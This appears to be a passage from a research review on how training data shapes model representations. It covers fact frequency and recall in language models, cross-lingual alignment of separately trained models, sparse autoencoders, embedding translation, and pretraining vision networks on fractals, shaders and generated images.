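Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model can use a bit of additional capacity M either to store a fact or to predict web text better. Storing the fact lowers the average error in proportion to f, the frequency of that fact in the training text. If the error on web text is C + A·M^(−α), additional capacity lowers it at the rate αA·M^(−α−1). Storing the fact is worthwhile only if f is large enough to compete with this, so the threshold frequency follows

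f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

Larger models should therefore learn rarer facts. The researchers made some biographies more common than others and trained models of several sizes. They measured an exponent of 1.15, close to the theoretical prediction of 1.28. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts 14 times rarer.

The researchers also raised each fact's frequency by deleting other facts. When trained on all 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of them. When the researchers kept only 56% of the people, without reducing the share of biographical text, recall over the full set rose to about 40%, but it was near zero when they kept 62.5%. The model learned more facts from a dataset that contained fewer, which is strong evidence that frequency causes recall.

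The thresholds of one to four thousand co-occurrences that Merullo and colleagues found can't be general constants if a fact can remain unlearned after 3,000 exposures. The model that failed to learn such facts was a hundredth the size of OLMo-7B, and hundreds of thousands of equally common biographies were competing for its capacity. The effect of size also looks different in the two studies. OLMo-1B needed 2.2 times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B, whereas an exponent of 1.15 would imply about nine times as many. But the first threshold is for linearity and the second is for recall, and they may not change with size in the same way.

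Even recall depends on the form of the training text as well as on frequency. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models were trained on a set of facts written only as plain statements and then had to complete them in other forms, such as a list. When all the other facts in training were also statements, the models completed none of the lists correctly. Writing 5% of the other facts in these forms raised the score to 38%, and writing 20% in these forms raised it to 74%. Paraphrasing 5% as ordinary sentences instead gave 0.3%. The tested facts always appeared only as statements, so the improvement came from how the other facts were written.

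On average, a fact's frequency predicts recall very well. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that an OLMo model recalls it. Individual facts are less predictable. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps. Between tests, the model forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times in that interval and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

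### Knowing a fact and representing it linearly

None of these experiments measured linearity, so they don't show that repeating a fact makes its representation simpler. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured linearity in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, but kept all facts equally common. They trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations, assigning the answers at random. When the embeddings were learned and had enough dimensions, a linear map could read the answer to every relation from a subject's embedding almost perfectly.

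They then froze the embeddings at random values and trained only the rest of the network. With more dimensions, the model could still memorise every fact, but a linear map could no longer recover the answers from the embeddings. Linear structure therefore doesn't require some facts to be more common than others. The same data can produce it or not, depending on which parts of the network are trained. The experiment doesn't show how many repetitions are necessary.

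Whether a fact appears to be represented linearly also depends on the method of measurement. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five released language models, using many more examples than the eight used to build an LRE. The probes could predict the model's output direction for the correct answer, for which the Jacobian method had found no linear encoding. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) used another kind of probe and also found linearity in several cases. Its results depended on the layer but only slightly on the wording of the question. For relations between word forms, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that the matrix works nearly as well without the offset. A low LRE score may therefore reflect only the failure of this formula, and the answer may still be easy to read from the subject's vector.

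Whether a model represents a relation linearly seems to affect what it can learn next. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) replaced the answers of known relations with arbitrary words, so that every European place might be paired with "crab" and every Asian one with "zebra". They fine-tuned models on some places without revealing the rule, then tested whether a model that had learned "crab" for Paris would also give it for Munich.

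Across 70 relations, success correlated with how well a linear probe could read the original answers before fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for recall, the numbers of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects appeared in the training text. A model can thus recall two relations equally well but learn to use one better than the other. If frequency makes representations more linear, rare facts would be harder for the model to use even when it has memorised them. Testing this would require training the same model on the same facts at several frequencies and measuring both linearity and recall.

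### Concept frequency in image-text models

Frequency also predicts how well image-text models recognise concepts. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) counted how often concepts appeared in these models' training data and compared the counts with zero-shot accuracy. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each equal gain required multiplying the data by about the same factor. As a made-up example, if ten times as many images of a concept raised accuracy by 8 points, another 8 points would take a hundred times the original number.

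This trend has no visible threshold, unlike the results for biographies. Individual concepts could still have one, because an average over many concepts with different thresholds would rise smoothly. The researchers again observed the frequencies rather than setting them, so common concepts may also have been easier to recognise for other reasons. As with CLIP's failures on sketches, low accuracy on a rare concept doesn't prove that the image encoder represents it poorly.

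## Do language models trained on different languages or corpora learn the same things?

English and Spanish text have few words in common, but much of it describes the same countries, foods and seasons. If a model's representations come from the statistics of its training text, English and Spanish models should have similar representations to the extent that the statistics of their texts match.

In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the dot products of word vectors reproduce a table of word co-occurrences. If the Spanish table were the English one with every word translated, the two sets of vectors would have the same dot products, so they could differ only by a rotation or reflection, which leave dot products unchanged. Real tables won't match exactly. For example, January is a summer month in Argentina, so text from there is more likely to mention it alongside the beach.

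### Aligning two languages without a dictionary

By 2013, researchers had found that a linear map fitted to 5,000 pairs of translated words could translate many other words too. Put the vectors of the known pairs in the columns of X and Y. The rotation W that brings WX closest to Y is

W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ.

In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) found a rotation, W, that maps one language's word vectors onto another's, without using any known translation pairs. They started from vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. They trained a small network, called a discriminator, to tell the rotated vectors of one language from the vectors of the other, while gradient descent adjusted W to make the discriminator fail. When it fails completely, the two clouds of vectors overlap. This works only because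 the clouds are lopsided, since a perfectly round cloud would look the same after any rotation.

The overlap was rough at first, so the researchers picked frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages, treated these pairs as a dictionary, and recomputed W with the formula above.

They also had to deal with hubs, words that lie close to so many others that they would be chosen as the translation of almost anything. Instead of the plain cosine, they scored a word x and a candidate translation y by

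2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y),

where r is a word's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.70 with Wx and an average of 0.60, while the right translation has a cosine of 0.65 and an average of 0.40. Leaving out r(Wx), which is the same for both, the hub scores 0.80 and the right translation 0.90.

The table gives the percentage of 1,500 English words for which the first choice among 200,000 candidates was correct:

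| From English to | No dictionary | 5,000-word dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

The choice of corpus mattered too. From English to Italian, the method without a dictionary scored 66.2% with vectors trained on Wikipedia and 45.1% with older vectors trained on crawled web pages. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the text rather than the training method. They also aligned pairs of English vector sets. Two sets trained on the same corpus from different starting weights aligned perfectly, but a set trained on Wikipedia was harder to align with one trained on Gigaword, a news archive, especially for rare words.

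### Where the alignment fails

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried the same method on more languages. For comparison, they also fitted a rotation using words spelled the same in both languages as a crude dictionary.

| From English to | No dictionary | Identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
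| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |

Søgaard and colleagues suggest that the failures depend more on how a language marks grammatical relations on its words than on its distance from English. Distance doesn't fully explain them, since the method worked for Hungarian and Chinese. The score for Finnish was still zero with a corpus of 1.7 billion words, so a shortage of text wasn't the cause there. The method scored 29.6% from Estonian to Finnish, which are closely related.

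A score of zero mostly means that the search missed a rotation that exists. The search succeeded for all three languages when it was given identical words, and about one run in ten without them did as well as the runs for Turkish. Reducing the vectors from 300 dimensions to 40 raised the score for Finnish to 15.3% and for Greek to 24.2%. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) reports that the two languages' nearest-neighbour networks become more similar in fewer dimensions, which may explain the improvement.

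Søgaard and colleagues also found differences between languages. They linked words to their nearest neighbours in each language and compared the graphs for words and their translations. The graphs didn't match even for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German equivalents. Across eight language pairs, translation scores were worse when the graphs differed more, a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.89.

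The researchers then varied the subject matter, using Wikipedia, European Parliament proceedings and medical documents, with 1.1 million sentences from each source in each language. From English to Spanish, the method scored 46.5% with Wikipedia on both sides and also worked when both corpora were parliamentary or both medical. When the two corpora came from different sources, the score was close to zero. Using identical words again made the method work for many of these combinations, so the search caused part of the failure here too. The score was also zero when both corpora were Wikipedia but the vectors came from two different embedding algorithms, and a difference in content can't explain that result.

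### Sentences in separately trained transformers

Unlike word embeddings, transformers use context, which could make them either more similar across languages or less similar. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers from the Goldfish family, each trained on a single language. The main models have the same architecture and 125 million parameters. Each was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text, adjusted for how much text its language needs to convey the same content. The models share no weights or vocabulary, and English made up at most 0.1% of the training text for the other languages.

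The researchers gave each model the same sentences in its own language and computed CKA between the models' last layers. Across all 36 pairs of nine languages, CKA averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled one side so that translations no longer lined up. For single words, it averaged 0.38, compared with 0.03 when shuffled. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64, and the difference in syntax between two languages best predicted their score. CKA rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Five larger models from different research groups, each with roughly a billion parameters, averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 when shuffled.

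Zhou and colleagues argue that the gap between matched and shuffled sentences isolates shared meaning, but the gap probably also reflects surface similarities. A sentence and its translation usually have similar lengths and contain the same names and numbers, and shuffling breaks those matches too.

Their next test is harder to pass that way. They fitted one rotation per language pair on about 4,000 translated sentences, then used it to find the translations of new sentences among about a thousand candidates. This found the right translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. More flexible maps, including a small neural network, did worse. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for transcripts of TED talks in ten languages, with a different pretrained model for each language. Comparing the vectors directly found almost no translations,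 and rotating them first helped substantially.

The most demanding test moved a fact from one model to another. The researchers ran the English model on "The capital of France is" and saved its vectors at the word "France". They then gave the German model a German sentence asking for another country's capital, and replaced its vectors for that country with the rotated English vectors for France. This raised the probability that the German model gave to Paris for 85% of country pairs. The German model's own vectors for France raised it for 98%, and random vectors for about half. Across five target languages, including Chinese and Japanese, the rotated vectors succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases, compared with 76% to 98% for the target model's own vectors.

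Zhou and colleagues found the rotation using ordinary sentences and did not adjust it for capitals, so the result is good evidence that separately trained models encode countries in compatible ways. They say the insertion flips the prediction, but their measure requires only that the inserted country's capital become more probable, not that it become the model's answer. For each language, they also started the insertion at whichever layer gave the best results. Unlike Conneau and colleagues, they needed translated sentences to find the rotation.

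### One circuit in two languages

Similar vectors could still come from different computations. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared circuits, the sets of components that together perform a task. Most of these components were attention heads, the units in each transformer layer that carry information from one word's position to another's.

Their task was to complete sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 small, an English model, does this:

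1. Duplicate-token heads, at the second "Susan", attend to the first one and register that the name has occurred before. Other heads that follow repeated sequences help with this.
2. Inhibition heads use that signal to stop later heads from attending to either "Susan".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the name that remains, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same steps in a distilled version of CPM, a Chinese model with the same architecture and number of parameters. To find the heads that matter for the task, they ran the model on a sentence and on an altered version of it, copied one head's activations from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much the answer changed. The main steps were the same in both models, although they had learned from entirely different text.

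The circuits weren't identical. GPT-2 also has heads that lower the probability of the names, but the researchers didn't find these in CPM. CPM instead has a copy-suppression head, which reads directly from the duplicate-token heads and makes the repeated name less likely. This difference probably isn't due to Chinese, because other researchers had already found copy-suppression heads in Pythia, an English model. CPM was also worse at the task, ranking the right name first for 57.5% of sentences, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2.

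To study a grammatical difference between English and Chinese, Zhang and colleagues used sentences like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked." English changes the verb, while the Chinese version repeats it unchanged. They ran this test only on Qwen2-0.5B, a model trained on both languages. Some attention heads copied the verb, and disabling them hurt performance in both languages. Two other heads favoured past-tense forms and were often active in English but not in Chinese. Disabling the feed-forward parts of the last few layers, which process each position separately, cut the share of correct top answers from 58.1% to 17.7% in English, but only from 25.1% to 24.2% in Chinese.

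So Qwen adds components for English inflection to a process that it uses for both languages. Training a multilingual model favors reusing components, because every language has to fit into the same weights. The past-tense experiment therefore isn't evidence that separately trained English and Chinese models would divide the task among their components in the same way. A Chinese-only model would probably lack the verb-inflection step, but it might still have something like the past-tense heads. In Qwen, those heads also promoted Chinese verbs with the suffix 了, which often marks a completed action.

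### Removing a topic from the corpus

Keeping the language fixed and changing only the text removes the effects of grammar and vocabulary. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B on C4, a cleaned collection of web text. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from 4chan, a forum full of abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%.

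They first studied a much smaller case, a transformer with only four dimensions for 12 features. With so little room, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. For each feature i with direction v_i, a vector of length 1, they defined its entanglement as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j.

A feature's overlap is 0 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with another. For N features in M dimensions, at least one feature must have an overlap of √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) or more, which here is √(8/44) ≈ 0.43. Features that were rare in the training data overlapped more with other features. Making them more common reduced their overlap towards the average of about 0.8.

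Researchers trained linear probes on each attention head of OLMo models to tell toxic text from harmless text. The probes were more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on C4 alone, but only by about 0.9 percentage points on average. More heads also had high accuracy in the model with 4chan. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to the direction of each model's best probe, about 11 were toxic words in the model with 4chan and about 6 in the model without it, so leaving out 4chan weakened the representation of toxicity without removing it.

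That is direct evidence that the corpus affects a representation, but it has two weaknesses. Adding 4chan data also gave the model more training text, and the statistical comparison treated each head as an independent sample, although heads in the same network aren't independent. Even cleaned web text contains some toxic language, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a topic is nearly absent.

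In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a classifier to find medical words and phrases in an educational web corpus, then trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on the corpus without letting them learn from those words and phrases. The largest model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. When the researchers also hid the medical words and phrases from the model during training, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, giving a model that matched an unfiltered one trained with about a 30th of the computing power.

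These are measures of behaviour, so the model could still have a weak or partly organised representation of medicine. Rathi and Radford point out that if a model still receives medical words as context but isn't trained to predict them, it might learn to represent them in order to predict the words around them.

### Ending the corpus at a date

Some researchers have trained models only on text from before a certain date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose training text stops, at least nominally, in 1840. To test the cutoff, the researchers measured the model's surprisal on year-by-year chronicles that later historians compiled. Surprisal is high when a model gives the actual text a low probability. It rose gradually instead of jumping at 1840, and the rise began before then because most of the court chronicles in the training corpus end in 1820.

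A similar rise appeared in other models of older Chinese text, including one trained on a collection that contains the test work. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that the cutoff caused it.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language settings between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probabilities they gave to different answers, but commercial models did much better when the models had to write the answers themselves. That could reflect the commercial models' greater general ability rather than better knowledge of the period.

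Both tests measure what the models predict, not how they represent the past internally. A model such as the one in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) could help researchers study those representations. If Wikipedia's coverage of the two world wars caused the kinks in Karkada and colleagues' curve of years, vectors learned from text written before 1914 should form a curve without those kinks.

### Whether the measuring tool depends on its own data

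Comparing models feature by feature requires a way to find the features, such as a sparse autoencoder. This small network converts a model's activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector by adding up each feature's direction multiplied by its strength. Researchers train it on a model's activations on a body of text, then interpret each direction as a possible concept.

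The choice of text limits what the autoencoder can find, because training doesn't penalize it for missing features that never appear in the text. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes a way to avoid relying on an outside dataset. The amount of text also matters. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder can rebuild activations well after relatively little training, but needs more data before separate runs reliably find the same features.

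Even training on the same text doesn't guarantee the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features. If two such autoencoders, one trained on news and the other on fiction, shared 25%, the text would explain little of the difference, because 70% of the features would have differed anyway.

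If an autoencoder finds a feature in an English model but not in a Chinese one, that is weak evidence that the models differ. Groups of features may be more reliable evidence, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the spaces they span are reproducible even when the individual features are not.

### Translating between embedding models

Text embedding models turn a whole passage into one vector, mainly for search. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea behind dictionary-free translation to these models. Their method, vec2vec, learns to convert one model's vectors into another's without needing any passage that both models have embedded.

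The method uses small networks to map both models' vectors into a shared space and back out. As in the work on word vectors, discriminators push the translated vectors to look like real ones. To preserve meaning, translating a vector to the other space and back must also return the original, and the dot products between passages must stay about the same. In a test on one pair of models, dropping either condition cut the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

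The researchers trained vec2vec on a million vectors from each model, using different Wikipedia-based passages for each. They then translated a new passage's vector from one model to the other and checked whether the nearest vector from the second model belonged to the same passage. Three of the five main models are built on the language model BERT, one on T5 and one on RoBERTa.

| Test passages | Candidates | Correct, different backbones | Correct, both BERT |
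|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-based | 8,192 | 82% to 100% | 99% to 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% | 91% to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 60% | 46% to 100% |

On the Wikipedia-based passages, the average cosine between translated and true vectors reached 0.92 for the best pair. Jha and colleagues see the results as strong support for a universal structure in text representations. The successful matching between different backbones is impressive, since chance would be about 0.01%. But matching was much worse on medical records, even though the cosines stayed between 0.66 and 0.85. The translated vectors were apparently in roughly the right region but not close enough to the true ones to identify one record among thousands of similar ones.

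Finding a translation also depended partly on luck. When the two models had different backbones, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed number of passes, compared with 14 of 15 when both used BERT. The main results come from the best of several runs.

It is also unclear how separate the models were. Jha and colleagues say that their models had different training data, but they don't measure how much of it overlapped. On the Wikipedia-based passages, the three BERT models' vectors could be matched almost perfectly without translation. Networks with independent random starting weights wouldn't have matching units, so these three presumably started from the same pretrained weights. On medical records, leaving their vectors untranslated worked at least as well as translating them with vec2vec in every case. The evidence for a universal structure therefore comes from the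 pairs with different backbones, and the models in those pairs may also have learned from some of the same text.

*mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces vec2vec's networks with linear transformations. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies the idea to brain scans of people looking at natural images. It uses rotations to translate between different people's scans, and finds those rotations without using scans of two people seeing the same picture. The result is limited to natural images, just as vec2vec worked best on text like its training passages.

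### Shared subject matter

Language models trained on different languages learn similar relations among common concepts. They arrange sentences similarly enough that a single rotation can match most sentences to their translations, and a country's vector can carry over from an English model to a Japanese one. At least one computation also has the same main steps across languages. Models are less similar in details that depend on a particular language or subject, such as how rare words relate to one another or how one medical record differs from the next. Individual autoencoder features often change even when only the random seed does.

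But most of these experiments changed the language while keeping the subject matter similar. The word vectors that aligned best came from Wikipedias, which cover many of the same topics. When Søgaard and colleagues changed the subject matter too, alignment without a dictionary usually failed, even between English and Spanish.

Zhou and colleagues' method would give a fairer test because it uses known translations, so it doesn't depend on a search happening to succeed. One could train an English model on medical text and two Spanish models, one on medical text and one on parliamentary debates, then fit a rotation from the English model to each Spanish model. If the two rotations worked equally well, the shared structure would have to come from something more general than a common subject.

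## What can a network learn from images that show no real objects?

Vision researchers can train networks on procedural images, which a mathematical rule or a short program generates without using photographs. Whoever writes the rule controls every statistic of the images, including their colours, edges and variety. A network trained only on these images was never given a picture of a dog or a car. If its representation still helps to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cars, the benefit must come from structure that the procedural images share with photographs, or from the architecture. Comparing the network with an untrained one of the same architecture separates these two explanations.

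### Fractals, dead leaves and shaders

Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, built a dataset called FractalDB from fractals, which are shapes that contain smaller copies of themselves. Each fractal comes from a set of maps, known as an iterated function system. A map moves a point (x, y) to

(ax + by + e, cx + dy + f),

so a, b, c and d rotate and stretch, while e and f shift. The recipe for one category is:

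1. Pick a number of maps between 2 and 8, and draw the six numbers for each map at random between −1 and 1.
2. Give each map a probability in proportion to how it scales areas (its determinant, ad − bc).
3. Start from some point, pick a map at random with these probabilities, move the point and draw a dot there. Repeat about 200,000 times.
4. Keep the category only if the dots fill enough of the picture.

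For example, suppose three maps all halve x and y. The first does nothing else, the second then adds 0.5 to x, and the third then adds 0.5 to y. Each step picks one map at random, with a probability of 1/3 for each. Starting from (0, 0) and picking the second, third, third and first maps gives (0.5, 0), (0.25, 0.5), (0.125, 0.75) and (0.0625, 0.375). After thousands of steps, the dots form the Sierpinski triangle, which consists of three half-size copies of itself.

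Multiplying one of the numbers by a factor such as 0.6 or 1.4 produces variants of the same fractal. The standard version of FractalDB has 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each. The network learns to predict each image's category, so nobody has to label the images. Later datasets of this kind use tilings, contours and sinusoidal patterns, according to *FDSML* (2026).

*Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (Baradad, Wulff and colleagues, 2021) compared many other ways to generate training images. Dead-leaves images are among the simplest. A program places shapes of random size at random positions until they cover the canvas, so some shapes partly hide others. Structured noise starts from random pixels and adjusts them to match chosen statistics of photographs, such as the frequency spectrum. When a photograph is broken into waves, their strength falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f^α, with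 α near 1, so gradual changes are much stronger than fine detail. The team also generated images with an untrained StyleGAN, an image-generating network, setting up its random weights so that the output contained oriented edges.

These recipes took expertise to design. In *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning*, Baradad, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead collected about 21,000 shaders, short graphics programs that people had posted on Twitter and the website Shadertoy. Each draws a moving abstract pattern whose frames serve as training images.

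### How close they come to photographs

The table gives linear-probe accuracy for ResNet-50s, each trained on 1.3 million images of one kind with the same self-supervised method. The last two columns are averages over groups of other datasets. "Everyday" datasets contain ordinary photos, and "specialised" ones contain images such as medical scans and aerial views.

| Training images | ImageNet | Everyday | Specialised |
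|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.4% | 11.0% | 54.3% |
| Dead leaves | 20.0% | 35.9% | 74.2% |
| FractalDB | 23.9% | 38.8% | 76.9% |
| Shaders | 30.3% | 45.2% | 80.8% |
| Untrained StyleGAN | 38.1% | 54.2% | 81.7% |
| Shaders, blended | 44.8% | 57.2% | 84.1% |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 55.6% | 59.7% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% | 65.9% | 85.0% |

On ImageNet, training on blended shaders closed about four-fifths of the gap between random weights and training on Places365, a set of scene photographs. Places365 is a fairer comparison than ImageNet training, which uses the same kind of pictures as the test. On specialised images, blended shaders did as well as Places365, so scene photographs have almost no advantage when the test pictures look nothing like them. However, an untrained network already scores 54% on the specialised images, which leaves less room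 for differences to appear.

Kataoka and colleagues tested FractalDB by fine-tuning instead, which lets every weight change. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a ResNet-50 reached 62.7% from random weights, 77.3% after pretraining on 10,000 fractal categories, 76.9% after Places365 and 84.6% after ImageNet. On ImageNet, pretraining on fractals lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 71.5%, but Places365 lowered it to 71.4%, so the loss isn't specific to fractals. Later versions did better. *FDIF* (2026) cites a transformer that reached 83.8% on ImageNet after pretraining on a larger fractal dataset, close to the result of pretraining on 300 million photographs. But the transformer also learned from over a million labelled photographs during fine-tuning, so its accuracy shows that fractals provide good starting weights, but not that they provide the features the final network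 uses.

### Variety, realism and shortcuts

Baradad and colleagues looked for properties that predicted accuracy across about twenty of the 2021 image sets. Having a natural frequency spectrum correlated only weakly with accuracy, though spectral exponents (α) between 1.4 and 1.7 seemed to help. Colour had a clearer effect, and sets whose colours were less like those of photographs tended to give lower accuracy (r = −0.57).

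The diversity of the artificial images predicted accuracy better than their realism did. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the artificial ones, correlated with accuracy at 0.83. Precision, the share of artificial images that fall within the range of the real ones, correlated at −0.67 because the most realistic sets, such as scenes from game engines, were also very repetitive. Among sets with equal recall, precision helped slightly. Variety within a single image also helped up to a point, because training on pairs of crops teaches little if the two crops have nothing in common.

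The shader experiments tested variety directly by fixing the total at 100,000 images and varying the number of programs that generated them. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs. Using 200 times as many images from the same programs, with a fresh set for each of the 200 training passes, raised ImageNet accuracy only from 44.8% to 45.2%. Experiments with fractals gave similar results. *Pre-training Vision Transformers with Very Limited Synthesized Images* (2023) kept a single image per fractal category, and *Scaling Backwards* (2024) reports that the resulting 1,000 images worked at least as well as the original million. These results show clearly that the training distribution can matter far more than the number of examples.

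Variety alone isn't enough. The network could tell most raw shaders apart by their background colour, which probably let it do well on the training task without learning much else. Blending six frames from different programs into each image removed this shortcut and raised accuracy from 30.3% to 44.8%, but the same blending lowered accuracy for the StyleGAN images from 38.1% to 31.7%.

In *Shaping Useful Noise*, Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026) propose a more precise criterion. They use a model that estimates how probable any image is as a photograph. Plain scenes get high probabilities and densely textured ones get low probabilities, with real photographs covering the whole range. They rank each artificial image by this probability as a percentile among real photographs, then measure how far the percentiles are from being evenly spread. An even spread scores 0. If every image were as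 probable as the median photograph, the score would be 0.25. Gaussian noise scored 0.5, the maximum, because its images are less probable than practically any photograph.

Across nine datasets, lower scores went with higher linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet (rank correlation −0.87). But the three purely procedural sets had the three highest scores and the three lowest accuracies, while most of the others came from generators that had learned from photographs, so the correlation may partly reflect that difference. Choi and colleagues also report that the measure predicts success for the 2021 image sets, which is better evidence because nearly all of those sets involve no trained generator.

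Procedural images contain some information about the world, because their designers knew the statistics of photographs and used them to choose settings. The 2022 team, for example, chose how to blend shaders by measuring which method produced images closest to ImageNet's. Such choices convey a few statistics of photographs in general, but nothing about any object.

### A network with a memory of real images

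A linear probe trained on photographs adds some knowledge from them. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, kept that knowledge outside the network. They trained a small vision transformer only on shader images, which they mixed in a new way. The colours of one image divide the canvas into regions, and two other images fill them. They then stored the network's vectors for labelled photographs in a database. To classify a new photograph, the system finds the nearest stored vectors and takes their most common label, so none of its weights depend on photographs.

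| Training images | Flowers | Birds | Food | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Mixed shaders | 75.2% | 27.1% | 48.7% | 37.9% |
| Photographs of scenes | 59.5% | 19.1% | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | 83.4% | 55.2% | 64.5% | 68.9% |

The shader network was better than the one trained on scenes at telling apart species of flowers and birds. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the scene network uses capacity on associations that don't help with these tasks, though they didn't test this. On a test of which of two pictures is more similar to a third, the best shader network matched people's choices 82.4% of the time, within a percentage point of the scene network.

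The shader network is weak at recognising which parts belong to one object. Its features separate a bicycle from the background well, but it gives the hub and spokes of a wheel dissimilar vectors, whereas networks trained on photographs give them similar ones. Training pushes crops of the same image towards the same vector, and hubs and spokes often appear together in photographs, even though they look different. Shader images contain no wheels, so the shader network can only relate these parts by their appearance.

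This causes errors when the network searches its memory. For a photograph of a weighing scale, it found a picture from another class with similar-looking regions. The errors were worst when the system had to label each small region of a picture from memory, because part of one object often looks like part of something else.

The evidence for this explanation comes largely from inspecting examples, but one measurement supports it. The main directions of each network's features accounted for 36.7% of the variation in people's outlines of objects when the weights were random, up to 55.9% after training on shaders, and 62.1% after training on photographs of scenes. Shaders therefore provided up to about three-quarters of the improvement over random weights that photographs did.

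Kataoka and colleagues froze some layers of a ResNet-50 trained on fractal images and fine-tuned the rest on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With the first three of its five blocks frozen, accuracy was 89.3%, above the 87.6% of a network trained from random weights. Freezing the fourth block as well lowered accuracy to 82.7%, and freezing all five lowered it to 49.4%. This suggests that the network could reuse its early features for photographs but had to relearn the later ones. The researchers didn't run the same test on a network trained on photographs, whose last layers would presumably also need some adjustment.

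Networks therefore seem to need only generic image structure to learn features for edges, textures, contours and boundaries between regions, and these features are enough to judge whether two pictures look alike. Grouping parts that look different, or recognising that two dissimilar pictures show the same kind of thing, depends on data about the world. These experiments measured performance, not the features themselves. Comparing the features directly would help test whether separately trained networks resemble one another because they were trained on shared web data.

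### Generated photographs

Text-to-image models can also produce unlimited training images, but these aren't procedural in the same sense because the models learned from captioned photographs on the web. The images therefore reflect the distribution of those photographs, along with any omissions or exaggerations the models introduced.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) measured how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained on generated images instead of photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on real ImageNet photographs classified 73.0% of real test photographs correctly. Accuracy dropped to 45.5% when the training images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022. Newer generators make more attractive pictures, but training on their images lowered accuracy further, to 28.2% for the large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, 19.3% for Flux-dev and 9.9% for Qwen.

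The networks had learned their training images well. On new images from the same generator, the network trained on Qwen images scored 97.9% and the one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images scored 79.6%. The newer generators apparently draw each class so typically that the classes are easy to separate, and the network is never trained on the variety found in real examples. This fits the finding from procedural images that realism helps little without diversity.

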